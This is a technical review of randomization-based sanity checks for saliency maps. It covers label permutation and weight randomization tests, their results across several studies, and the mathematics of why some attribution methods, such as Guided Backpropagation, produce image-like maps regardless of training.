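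The noisy boxes make this a weaker intervention than a permutation. A slightly shifted box still shows roughly where the object is, so the detector could learn to find objects but not to identify them. A faithful map might then still highlight the object, so the result would have been hard to interpret if the maps had been similar.

Padmanabhan and colleagues judged the maps by eye and found that training on random labels changed them for both classes and boxes. The random-label maps were smoother, while the true-label maps had sharp features. The difference was substantial for a chain. For a drink carton, the random-label map consisted of patches, and the true-label map showed the carton more sharply. In another example, only the texture and the size of the scores changed. They concluded that none of the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, failed the test.

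In the examples for SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, the highest scores in the two maps differ by a factor of more than ten trillion. In one pair they are $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$ and $3.1 \times 10^{-17}$. Such a gap could arise if the method explained a class probability very close to 0 or 1, where the gradient of the probability almost vanishes. The gap alone would not mean that the detectors relied on different parts of the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues count the intensity of the scores as a difference between the maps, so the gap may have made it easier for a method to pass.

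Guided Backpropagation therefore has a poor result on MNIST and a good one on marine debris, even though its maps changed visibly in both experiments. Adebayo and colleagues objected that the new map still looked plausible, while Padmanabhan and colleagues accepted changes in texture and intensity as evidence of sensitivity. Telling whether the method really behaved differently on the two tasks would require an agreed measure and a seed baseline.

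The 2023 paper also concludes that EfficientDet-D0 is the only detector whose explanations pass both the data and the weight tests, but its label experiment used only SSD with VGG16.

### A test on ImageNet

*Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* extends the label test to ImageNet. Its method builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves the image in small steps from a baseline to its full values. The new method also does this with the activations inside the network, and it averages the products of activations and gradients over all combinations of steps. The tested version uses ten steps for the image and ten for each of two internal layers, so every map is an average over 1,000 combinations.

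The researchers compared maps from a VGG-19 network trained on true labels and one trained on permuted labels, using 50,000 images. They presented the Spearman correlations in a box plot, described them as very low, and concluded that the method passes the test. In one example, using LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, the map for a handwritten 1 looked adequate after training on true labels but not after training on random ones.

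This experiment used the most image pairs of any described here, and the researchers measured similarity numerically instead of relying on pictures alone. But all 50,000 comparisons depend on the same two networks, and there is no baseline showing how low the correlation would be after retraining on the true labels with a different seed. The researchers also ran the label test only on their own method, although the main part of the paper compares it with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and others. A low correlation therefore does not show that the new method depends on labels more than those methods do.

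The lack of a persistent outline is easier to explain. The method's last step multiplies by the activations of an internal layer rather than by the pixels. Those activations depend on what the network has learned, so they can change when the labels change.

The researchers say that they trained the permuted-label model to more than 95 per cent accuracy, but they do not describe the training settings. This accuracy is hard to reach on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues only just reached it with Inception v3, and only without weight decay and similar measures. Anyone repeating the VGG-19 experiment would need to know which of these measures to switch off.

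### Damaged training data for molecules

Researchers can also compare each map with a known correct explanation, rather than with another model's map. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) did this with molecules in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*. A graph neural network represents each atom as a node and each chemical bond as an edge. If the task is to decide whether a molecule contains both a fluoride group and a carbonyl group, the correct explanation is the atoms in those two groups.

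To test faithfulness, the researchers damaged the training data to make the model's predictions worse, then measured how each saliency method responded. Ideally, the maps should identify the right atoms less accurately as the model deteriorates. If a method still highlighted the correct atoms when the model could no longer do the task, its maps would show something other than what the model had learned. DFKI cites this work in its catalogue as the source for randomizing only some of the labels.

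After partial randomization, comparing two models' maps does not show how much the maps should change. The drop in the model's accuracy is only an indication, because a model can make more mistakes while still using the right atoms, for example by combining the evidence from the two groups badly. A faithful map would then remain accurate, and the method would receive an unfairly low score.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested methods including gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, two versions of Grad-CAM, and CAM, the simpler method from which Grad-CAM developed. They recommend CAM where the architecture allows it and Integrated Gradients as a good substitute. For graphs that record only which nodes are connected, they recommend Grad-CAM. These recommendations combine faithfulness with three other criteria: whether the maps match the known answer, stay stable under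 small changes to the molecule, and are consistent across good models. The recommendations alone therefore don't show how the methods respond to labels.

Integrated Gradients did well on molecules but poorly on MNIST. On MNIST, multiplying by the input reproduces a shape that viewers recognise. In a molecule, the input to each node is a code for the type of atom, so multiplying by it does not outline the answer. As with text, the method's poor result on digits seems to depend on the kind of data.

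The same paper reports that explanations became less accurate late in training, even without overfitting or worse performance on new data. This matters for every label test because permuted-label models often need longer training than true-label models, so part of the difference between their maps could come from the length of training. Training both models for the same number of steps would remove this possible cause, but the true-label model would then continue training long after it had fitted its data.

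### The cost of a second training run

The label test takes a lot of computation because it requires training a new network. A researcher can randomize the weights of an existing model in seconds and compute new maps immediately. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, compared Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad maps at six stages of weight randomization on 40 images, without any additional training. The label test would have required training the network again until it had memorized a full set of permuted labels.

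Padmanabhan and colleagues randomized the weights of detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, but used marine debris images for the label test because, they say, training on COCO would have taken too long. Training time may also explain why Adebayo and colleagues left ImageNet out of their label test. They had downloaded their Inception v3 model already trained, and no version trained on permuted labels existed.

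The second training run often needs different settings, in which case the true-label model needs retraining too. Adding a seed baseline brings the total to at least three new networks, two trained on true labels and one on permuted labels. Retraining also means testing the saliency method on a new model rather than the one people use.

Outside researchers cannot run the test on many widely used models because it requires the training data, which the developer may not have released. Models pre-trained on unlabelled text or images also have no class labels to permute at that stage, so the test can only cover later training on a labelled task, as it did with BERT.

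Retraining takes much less compute for small models. When Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues measured the accuracy of explanations, they trained 195 configurations for each combination of architecture, method and task, using a few thousand molecules per task. Many medical datasets are also small enough to make retraining practical, including for the kind of application Adebayo and colleagues used to motivate the test, in which a network learns diagnoses from scans.

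### Use in recent work

Researchers seem to randomize weights much more often than labels. *LAYER* (2025), which attributes predictions of low back pain to layers of tissue, replaced the network's weights with random ones, and the average size of the saliency scores fell significantly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies weight randomization to a vision transformer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to the last three fully connected layers of VGG16, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with existing ones on ImageNet photographs.

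Some recent papers add a different randomization that is easy to confuse with the label test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) combines random weights with shuffled pixels. Shuffling a test image's pixels destroys its shapes, so the saliency map should change, and the model does not need retraining. However, this tests whether the map responds to the image, not whether it responds to the relationship between images and labels. An edge detector would easily pass because the edges move with the pixels, but it would fail the label test because its output does not depend on the labels.

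Researchers still use the label test, but new examples appear to be rarer. The 2025 lung cancer study, for example, applied it to attention maps. According to the DFKI catalogue, researchers have reported the test only for methods that score input features. The catalogue lists just two sources for it, the 2018 paper and the work on molecules. This list is incomplete, since it omits the experiments on text and object detection, but nothing in the catalogue suggests that the test has become routine.

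Surveys show continued interest in this general type of check but do not establish a standard procedure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists failed sanity checks among the common problems of saliency methods. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2023), which surveys the use of explanation methods in more than 300 brain-imaging studies, reports that the field has no agreed way to validate explanations of trained models.

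### The main experiments and their results

The table separates how well each model fitted the altered labels from how the researchers compared the maps, because a verdict depends on both.

| Experiment | Model and data | Fit to altered labels | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Convolutional network and perceptron on MNIST and Fashion MNIST | Over 95% training accuracy | By eye; signed and absolute rank correlation | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM change; Guided Backpropagation changes but still marks most of the digit; Integrated Gradients and gradient times input change sign but keep the shape |
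| Kokhlikyan and colleagues, images | Classifier on MNIST | Not reported | By eye | Integrated Gradients keeps the digit with the multiplier and loses it without |
| Kokhlikyan and colleagues, text | BERT on SST2 | Not reported | By eye | Integrated Gradients maps differ |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | SSD with VGG16 on marine debris | 80% mean average precision on training data | By eye | No failure for Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
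| *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* | VGG-19 on ImageNet; LeNet-5 on MNIST | Over 95% training accuracy | Rank correlation for VGG-19; by eye for LeNet-5 | The proposed method passes |
| Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues | Graph neural networks on molecules | Varies, because the researchers damaged the data on purpose | Accuracy of the maps against known answers | No separate label verdict; CAM and Integrated Gradients recommended on four criteria together |

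## Telling dependence on labels from dependence on architecture

A saliency map can depend on the input shown, the network's architecture, the training inputs, and the pairing of those training inputs with labels. Permuting the labels changes only the pairing. If the map then stays the same, the label test doesn't show which of the other three produced it. Comparing the map with one from an untrained network narrows down the possibilities.

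### Four cases that add one influence at a time

| Case | Input | Architecture | Training inputs | Pairing | Isolated by comparison with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | Yes | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Random-weight model | Yes | Yes | No | No | Architecture |
| Permuted-label model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Training inputs and the act of fitting |
| True-label model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pairing of inputs with labels |

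An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data, so its output depends only on the image. A random-weight model is untrained, but its architecture still affects how it responds to an image. The permuted-label model has also processed the training images many times and fitted a label to each. Only the true-label model was trained on labels that match the images.

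The data randomization test compares the last two rows. The model parameter randomization test compares the true-label model with the random-weight model and skips the row between them, so a change in the map could come from the training images or from their labels. Comparing the permuted-label model with the random-weight model helps separate these two causes and needs no further training once the permuted-label model exists.

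The rows do not form a perfect sequence. Every saliency method needs a model, so the edge detector is a different procedure rather than the same method with one influence removed. The permuted-label model is not halfway between its neighbours, because only that model has to memorize arbitrary labels.

### The model parameter randomization test

Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started with the output layer and worked towards the input until the whole network was random. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and found the same results with a uniform distribution.

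Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's layers were randomized. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, which explains why the outline remained while the correlation fell, as it does in the label test.

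The finding that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps never changed was partly due to a bug in the 2018 code, which kept both methods' maps identical when the randomization reached the early layers. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) obtained different Guided Backpropagation maps and confirmed the bug. Their Guided Backpropagation maps still did not change when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16. The method therefore seems to ignore the layers near the output, but the 2018 result is not good evidence that it ignores the layers near the input.

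Adebayo and colleagues also show a hand X-ray for which Guided Backpropagation gives almost indistinguishable maps from a trained network and a completely random one. It is unclear whether the bug affected this example.

A method can also pass because a random network's output does not respond to the changes the method makes to the image. When *Playing the network backward* randomized all of a ResNet-50, the output stopped responding to the image regions that LIME and KernelSHAP switch on and off. Both methods then produced constant maps, which the paper assigned a similarity of zero by convention. This result is reasonable, but it is little evidence of how the methods treat a working model.

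### All four combinations of pass and fail

Suppose that a method passes a test if its maps change by clearly more than retraining with a new seed would change them.

A method that passes both tests produces maps that depend on training and on the labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both in 2018, although those tests did not include a seed baseline.

If a method fails both the data randomization test and the model parameter randomization test, training has little visible effect on its maps. The maps may depend on the input alone, as an edge detector's output does, or on both the input and the architecture. The two tests cannot separate these possibilities because they keep the architecture the same. A researcher could instead compare maps from random-weight models with different architectures. The task may also cause a failure, as Binder and colleagues note, citing Yona and Greenfeld.

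A method can also pass the weight test and fail the label test. Its maps then depend on training but hardly on which label went with which image. The maps may reflect learned input statistics, since the early layers of a convolutional network can align with the covariance of the images regardless of the labels. The network may also use the same features to memorize images as to classify them.

A method that shows how strongly the first layer responds at each point of an image would pass the weight test, because trained filters differ from random ones. It could still fail the label test, because the filters might be similar in the true-label and permuted-label models. Its maps would be accurate for the first layer but would not explain a diagnosis. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, expects a strong method to give low similarity in the label test because only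 the true-label maps reflect meaningful decision features. That expectation is too strict for a layer that both models learn in much the same way.

The remaining combination, failing the weight test and passing the label test, is possible but looks contradictory, because it is hard to see why the labels should matter if an untrained network gives the same map as the true-label model. It can happen if memorizing the permuted labels changes the weights in a way that neither random initialization nor ordinary training does. It can also happen if the researcher randomized only the top layers, or used a stricter standard of similarity for one test than for the other.

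Guided Backpropagation came closest to this combination in 2018, but the bug in the weight test may fully explain that result. Anyone who gets this pair of results should probably check the code and the seed baseline before looking for a deeper cause.

### How one convolution produces edges

Maps from a random-weight model can look sensible because of the architecture alone. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ across a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results:

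$$S(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big), \qquad (w * x)_{ij} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} w_{km}\, x_{i-k,\,j-m}$$

Away from the border, the pixel $x_{ij}$ contributes to nine filter responses. It enters the response at position $(i+k, j+m)$ with weight $w_{km}$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the response at $(i,j)$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The ReLU passes on the derivative of positive responses and blocks the rest, so the chain rule gives

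$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The pixel's own brightness does not appear in this formula. For a given filter, nine on-off values determine the gradient at each pixel, so away from the border the map can contain at most $2^9$, or 512, different values. In a uniform region, the nine are all on or all off, so the gradient is either the sum of the weights or zero. Near an edge, some can be on and others off, and the resulting different sum makes the edge stand out.

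A single row of pixels can show the effect. The filter below has three weights, $w_{-1} = 1$, $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = -3$, chosen for illustration. The row's brightness jumps from 1 to 5 in the middle, and the row continues past each end at that end's brightness.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter response | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
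| Active (1) or not (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is nonzero only around the edge between the two flat parts. It is zero within both parts, although one is five times as bright as the other. This filter is untrained. Different weights would change the values around the edge, but the map could still show the edge in the same place.

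The edge does not always appear in the map. If the brightness rose only from 1 to 1.4, every response would stay negative and the map would be zero everywhere. If all three weights were positive, every response would be positive and the map would be uniform. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues found the convolution analysis "rather hand wavy" and doubted that edges had to appear. The example partly supports this doubt because an edge in the image shows up in the map only if it switches some responses on or off.

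Another reviewer disagreed, arguing that edges in the map might not be a failure of the saliency method, because a one-layer convolution of this kind itself combines local pooling and edge detection. This objection is correct for the plain gradient. In the example, a tiny increase at pixel 5 raises the output by twice that amount and a tiny increase at pixel 2 doesn't change it, so the map accurately describes a model that responds to edges.

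A saliency map's resemblance to an edge detector's output is weak evidence against the method that produced it, because a network trained on photographs may well use edges. Adebayo and colleagues observed that the maps most similar to an edge detector's output came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also changed least in their tests. That lack of change is stronger evidence against these methods than the resemblance. The paper suggests only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to networks with many convolutional layers.

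The architecture is essential to the effect. In a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is white noise and shows no edges. Adebayo and colleagues point out that untrained networks can remove noise from a picture or fill in missing parts with no training data other than the picture itself, so an architecture can contain useful assumptions about images. A user might learn something about those assumptions from a map that depends only on the architecture, but nothing about what a particular network learned.

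### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

For Guided Backpropagation there is a more detailed theory. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, all with random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let $y_j$ be the $j$-th patch of the image, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $V_{ij}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the class score. Before rescaling, the part of the map that comes from patch $j$ is

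$$\sum_i h(V_{ij})\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]$$

For the plain gradient, $h(V) = V$. For Guided Backpropagation, $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$, because the method discards negative signals on the way back. This small difference has a large effect:

1. The ReLU in the forward pass keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch. They point in many directions, but their sideways parts cancel, so their average points in the direction of $y_j$.
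2. In the plain gradient, the weights $V_{ij}$ are negative as often as positive. The terms cancel on average and leave noise.
3. In Guided Backpropagation, the remaining weights are all positive, so the terms do not cancel. If $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights, the expected value of each term is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V, 0)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y_j > 0]\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}$$

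4. Putting every patch back in its place gives an approximate copy of the image.

The copy is only approximate even with very many filters, because dividing by the length $\|y_j\|$ gives faint and strong patches the same weight. The chosen class affects only $V$, and the average of the positive weights is the same for every class, so the map looks the same whichever class it is supposed to explain.

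Local connections matter because a filter that covers only a small patch leaves few pixel values to recover. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer of 3 by 3 pixel filters over three colours needs at most on the order of a thousand filters to bring the error below 0.1. A random convolutional network with 256 somewhat larger filters gave a recognisable picture of a cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

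This experiment separates the effect of architecture from that of the input better than an edge detector can. Both networks had random weights, and the picture and saliency method were the same, but only the convolutional network produced a recognisable map, so the input alone was not enough to produce one.

Training makes the recovery less complete. In a random VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation reproduced fine details across the whole picture, but in a trained VGG-16 it kept only some patches. Trained filters in the first layer tend to detect edges, so patches without edges produce little response, and later convolutional layers filter out more. Nie and colleagues tested which layers mattered by combining trained and random weights:

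| Random part of VGG-16 | Guided Backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer only | Blurry |
| First layer of the third convolutional block only | Clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth convolutional block only | Clean, without the background |
| Fully connected layers only | Almost the same as in the fully trained network |

These results agree with the corrected weight test, in which changes near the output had no visible effect. They may also explain the result of the label test on MNIST. If the true-label and permuted-label models have similar early filters, Guided Backpropagation could keep much of the digit in both models' maps. The maps could still differ in detail because the later convolutional layers are more specialised. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

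In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extend the argument to other methods that discard negative contributions. They show that it holds for any weight distribution that favours no direction, not only the normal distribution. When they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours some directions, the maps resembled the image much less closely.

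They also tried removing weights from the upper layers of VGG-16 instead of randomizing them. In the fully connected layers, they kept the connections from only 0.25 per cent of the input units. The maps lost much of their content, which had not happened under randomization. So a map that survives randomization can still depend on the weights. Random weights from a normal distribution happen to preserve the property that produces the map, so a failed weight test shows only that randomizing the weights in this way had no effect.

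### Methods that lose information from later layers

Sixt and colleagues found another way in which a saliency method can become insensitive to the layers near the output. Their proof concerns the $z^+$ rule, which some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation use. These methods start with the class score and pass it back through the network as "relevance", dividing it among the units of each lower layer. Under the $z^+$ rule, unit $j$ receives a share of the relevance of unit $i$ above it in proportion to its positive contribution:

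$$Z^+_{ji} = \frac{\max(w_{ij} h_j, 0)}{\sum_k \max(w_{ik} h_k, 0)}$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of the lower unit and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two. Passing relevance through $n$ layers multiplies $n$ matrices of this kind, and none of them contains a negative number. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix $C$ of rank 1 as the number of factors grows. Such a matrix has the form $C = c\gamma^T$, so for any starting vector $v$

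$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

The starting vector affects only the size and sign of the result. Because the display rescales the map, changing the starting vector can change the picture only by flipping its sign.

Suppose each layer has two units, and every unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts at the left unit, the split is 0.67 to 0.33 after one layer and 0.506 to 0.494 after four. If it all starts at the right unit, the split after four layers is 0.494 to 0.506, so two classes that start with opposite relevance end up with almost the same map.

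The proof does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because discarding negative signals makes its backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured convergence directly. They placed two random signals at an upper layer, passed both back towards the input, and calculated their cosine similarity along the way. For most of the modified methods, including Guided Backpropagation, the similarity reached at least 0.99. With gradient times input, the signals did not converge, because negative values in the backward pass prevent different signals from aligning.

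In the label test, a converging method may give similar maps for the true-label and permuted-label models, even though the models differ, if permuting the labels mainly alters the later layers. The similarity then comes from how the method works in a deep network and does not show that the two models use the same evidence. A weight test that randomizes only the last layer can reveal this with little computation.

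### How much of the network to randomize

Randomizing layers from the top down can show which layers matter, but Binder and colleagues object to how researchers interpret the results. If the lower, still trained layers do not respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the output respond to it. An accurate method should give that pixel a low score both before and after the top layers are randomized, so some similarity between the two saliency maps is correct.

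Skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, add to the similarity between maps. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should not have changed much either. They also argue that large activations in the lower layers tend to dominate the maps regardless of the layers above. Zheng and colleagues dispute this claim about large activations. They ran Guided Backpropagation and two other methods from only the smallest tenth of the nonzero activations in a layer, and for higher layers the maps were almost the same as usual.

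The dispute leaves the four cases unchanged but limits which networks can count as random-weight models. A network with random upper layers and trained lower layers still contains information about the training images, and possibly about their labels, so it does not belong in the second row of the table. Hedström and colleagues recommend either randomizing from the input upwards or comparing maps only after the whole network is random. Complete randomization is better for separating architecture from training because it leaves no trained layers.

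The crop disease results in *FedXCrop* show how much the choice can matter. The table gives the rank correlation between maps before and after randomization, and each row includes the layers above it.

| Randomized part | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Next four blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

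The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned, determines much of its map. If image structure alone were responsible, the correlation should have stayed high when the earlier blocks became random, but in the last two rows it fell to 0.32 and then to 0.26. The high values in the first two rows more likely reflect trained features in the earlier blocks.

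*Hidden Monotonicity* treats its test of the last three layers as a complementary diagnostic, citing objections by Binder and colleagues. The test is reasonable for comparing sensitivity to the classifier, but it cannot show what the architecture contributes on its own.

Label permutation avoids this problem because the second network trains from scratch, so every layer can change. A partly randomized network keeps its trained early layers because the researcher did not randomize them. Two separately trained networks can also have similar early layers, but only because they share an architecture and trained on the same images.

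## What similar or different maps allow one to conclude

Researchers usually count similar maps from the true-label and permuted-label models as a failure of the saliency method, and different maps as a pass. The argument from failure is:

1. The two models use different evidence on the same input.
2. A faithful method therefore gives them different maps.
3. The method gives them similar maps.
4. So the method is not faithful.

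The argument is valid, but any of its three premises can be false in a given experiment.

### Whether the two models use different evidence

One reviewer of the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues was not fully convinced by the label test, because the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. The reviewer still hoped to see a difference between the maps. After reading the reply, the reviewer raised the paper's rating but thought the paper still lacked a thorough discussion of label permutation.

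The objection is strongest for MNIST. The background is black in nearly every picture, so the digit is almost all that distinguishes one image from another. A network must therefore respond to the digit whether it has memorized the label 8 for one particular 3 or learned to recognize 3s in general.

The two models' predictions on new digits agree only about one time in ten, so the models must process the pixels differently. But they could be combining the same features in different ways, which a saliency map may not show.

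### Identical maps from different computations

Two small functions of two pixels show how little a map may contain:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}$$

At the input (1, 1), $f$ and $g$ both return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each pixel a score of one half for both functions. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (½, ½), which look the same once each map is rescaled. But $f$ needs both pixels, so at (1, 0) it returns 0, while $g$ returns one half.

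Neither map is wrong, because each function relies equally on both pixels, but one score per pixel cannot show that $f$ depends on their combination. A faithful method is required to give different maps only if the models differ in something a map can represent, such as which pixels matter or in which direction. Digit classifiers that both respond to the strokes may not differ in that way, particularly if the maps are displayed without the signs of the scores.

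Whether the maps count as similar depends on the measure. On MNIST, shared black pixels alone can raise the absolute rank correlation to 0.98, and it is unclear what value to expect without a baseline from models that differ only in their random seed.

### A weaker conclusion that survives

Adebayo and colleagues also make the more modest argument that users should reject an explanation method for a task if the method's invariances conflict with what the task requires. Every method has invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave its output the same. Maps that do not change with the labels therefore cannot support a task that depends on the relationship between input and label.

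This holds whether the maps are similar because the method is unfaithful or because the two networks really do rely on the same pixels. In either case, a radiologist in the CT-scan example who was given identical maps could only guess whether a network had learned real or shuffled diagnoses.

The conclusion still requires similar maps, but they must now be similar in whatever the user relies on, whether the picture or the signed scores.

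The conclusion is also limited to the models and images tested. If a method's maps for single digits look similar whether the model was trained on true or permuted labels, its maps for more complex images might still differ. Maps that don't depend on the labels can also be useful for other tasks. Adebayo and colleagues mention a system that uses Guided Backpropagation to help find shadows in ultrasound images. Its developers can check the shadows directly, so the system could work well even if the maps contain no information about any diagnosis.

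The 2018 paper is inconsistent about its conclusion. Its abstract calls some methods independent of both the model and the data, while its last paragraph expresses the hope that the work will be a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods". The evidence supports the more cautious conclusion.

### How the task can make maps agree

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the 2018 results may reflect the tasks more than the methods. An MNIST image contains one object, which determines the label. If an untrained network already represents the image well, its map could reasonably highlight the digit, and the correct map for the trained network seems to do the same. ImageNet photographs may have a similar problem, since many show a single centred object.

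They express this as a causal graph with four variables: the task $T$, the image $X$, the model $M$ (trained or random) and the saliency map $S$. The map depends on the image and the model, and both of those depend on the task:

$$T \to X, \quad T \to M, \quad X \to S, \quad M \to S$$

The graph contains a second route from the model to the map, which runs back through the task and the image. Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of one variable on another. They correct for it by averaging over tasks:

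$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the model with random weights. If the maps differ on some tasks, $\Lambda(x)$ will normally be nonzero, even if the maps agree on ordinary MNIST.

"Confounder" may not be the right word for the task. The 2018 tests gave both models the same image, and in this graph holding the image fixed already blocks the path through the task. The task seems instead to change the size of the model's effect. Positive and negative differences could also cancel in the average. Whether or not this graph is right, a method can look insensitive on one task and sensitive on another.

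Yona and Greenfeld's first experiment uses a half-digit task. They deleted the bottom half of each MNIST image with probability one half and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. If this task and ordinary MNIST are equally likely beforehand, a given whole digit is twice as likely to come from ordinary MNIST, so the weights in the formula are 2/3 and 1/3. Yona and Greenfeld accept the 2018 finding that Guided Backpropagation's maps for the trained and random networks show almost no difference on ordinary MNIST. On the half-digit task, the maps clearly differed.

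In another experiment, each image showed a digit with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and another learned to identify the digit, each with 99 per cent test accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, but neither method did so for a random network.

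The last experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs in random positions. In each pair, one photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other came from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group. After fine-tuning, a ResNet18 reached about 77 per cent test accuracy. In the published example, the maps from both methods marked the espresso but not the other photograph. Maps from a random network and from a pre-trained network without fine-tuning marked both photographs.

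Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from a small number of examples. Their results still show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, which refutes a claim that it never does. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes more generally that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, model and task. A failed weight test shows that the architecture is strong enough to produce pictures that look like explanations for that combination, but it does not show how the method behaves with other models or tasks.

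### What carries over to permuted labels

Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with random ones. They mention label permutation in a footnote but set it aside, so they did not show that Guided Backpropagation passes the data randomization test on any task.

The criticism of MNIST also applies to the data randomization test, perhaps with more force, because a network that has memorized 60,000 permuted labels must have responded to the digits, whereas an untrained network may not represent them well.

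One of their experiments also comes close to a label test. Two networks learned from the same kind of image, one to name the shape and the other to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first and the digit for the second, so its maps can depend on which labels the network learned, at least when the labels correspond to different parts of the image. But both sets of labels were meaningful, so neither network had to memorize anything.

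The half-digit task would probably separate the true-label and permuted-label models too, though nobody seems to have run this version. A network can fit the true labels by checking whether the bottom half of the picture is empty, but it would need details from all over the digit to fit shuffled labels.

### A task with two objects

A fairer label test would need images for which a faithful method should produce different maps for the two models. Suppose every image contains photographs of an animal and a vehicle, side by side in random order, and the true label is the kind of animal. The true-label model can ignore the vehicle, but the permuted-label model has to tell tens of thousands of images apart, and details of the vehicle are as useful for that as details of the animal. A faithful method should mark only the animal for the true-label model and probably both objects for the permuted-label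 model.

If a method highlights both the animal and the vehicle for both models, the evidence against it is much stronger than on MNIST, because the true-label model did not need the vehicle to predict the label. If it highlights only the animal for both models, the method may be wrong, or the permuted-label model may have memorized its images from the animals alone.

A researcher can check without a saliency map whether the permuted-label model uses the vehicles in the images. They replace the vehicle in each training image with a different one and check whether the model still gives the label it memorized. If its accuracy falls to chance, it was using the vehicles. The true-label model serves as a control, because the same swap should hardly affect it. If the true-label model loses accuracy, either the new images are confusing for some other reason or that model was using the vehicles after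 all.

If each image contains only one object, faithful maps for both models would mark the same object, so the label test could detect only differences in sign or fine detail.

### What a pass proves

A useless method can easily pass. Suppose a program fills the map with random noise and uses the model's weights as the seed, so that the same model always gets the same map. The maps explain nothing, but they change when the weights change, so the method passes both randomization tests.

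A seed baseline exposes that trick, and any method that returns noise, but it does not expose every trick. Another program could measure the model's accuracy on held-out images, then return the output of an edge detector if the accuracy is above chance and noise otherwise. Two true-label models would get identical maps, and the permuted-label model would get an unrelated one. The program would do as well on the test as any real method could, without measuring which pixels the model uses.

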